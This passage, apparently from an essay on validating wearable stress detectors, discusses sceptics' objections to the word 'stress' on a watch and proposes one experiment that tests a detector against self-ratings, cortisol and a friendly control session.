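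Even if a detector passed all of these tests in seated office workers, the sceptics would still object to the word "stress" on a watch that people also wear to weddings and football matches. They could accept a more modest claim, such as one limited to the office or a prediction of something countable, like the wearer's next answer.

One experiment could test a detector against all of these definitions of stress if the same people gave ratings, had their cortisol measured and took part in a friendly control session. The detector might pass by one definition and fail by another, and the published results would have to include both outcomes.
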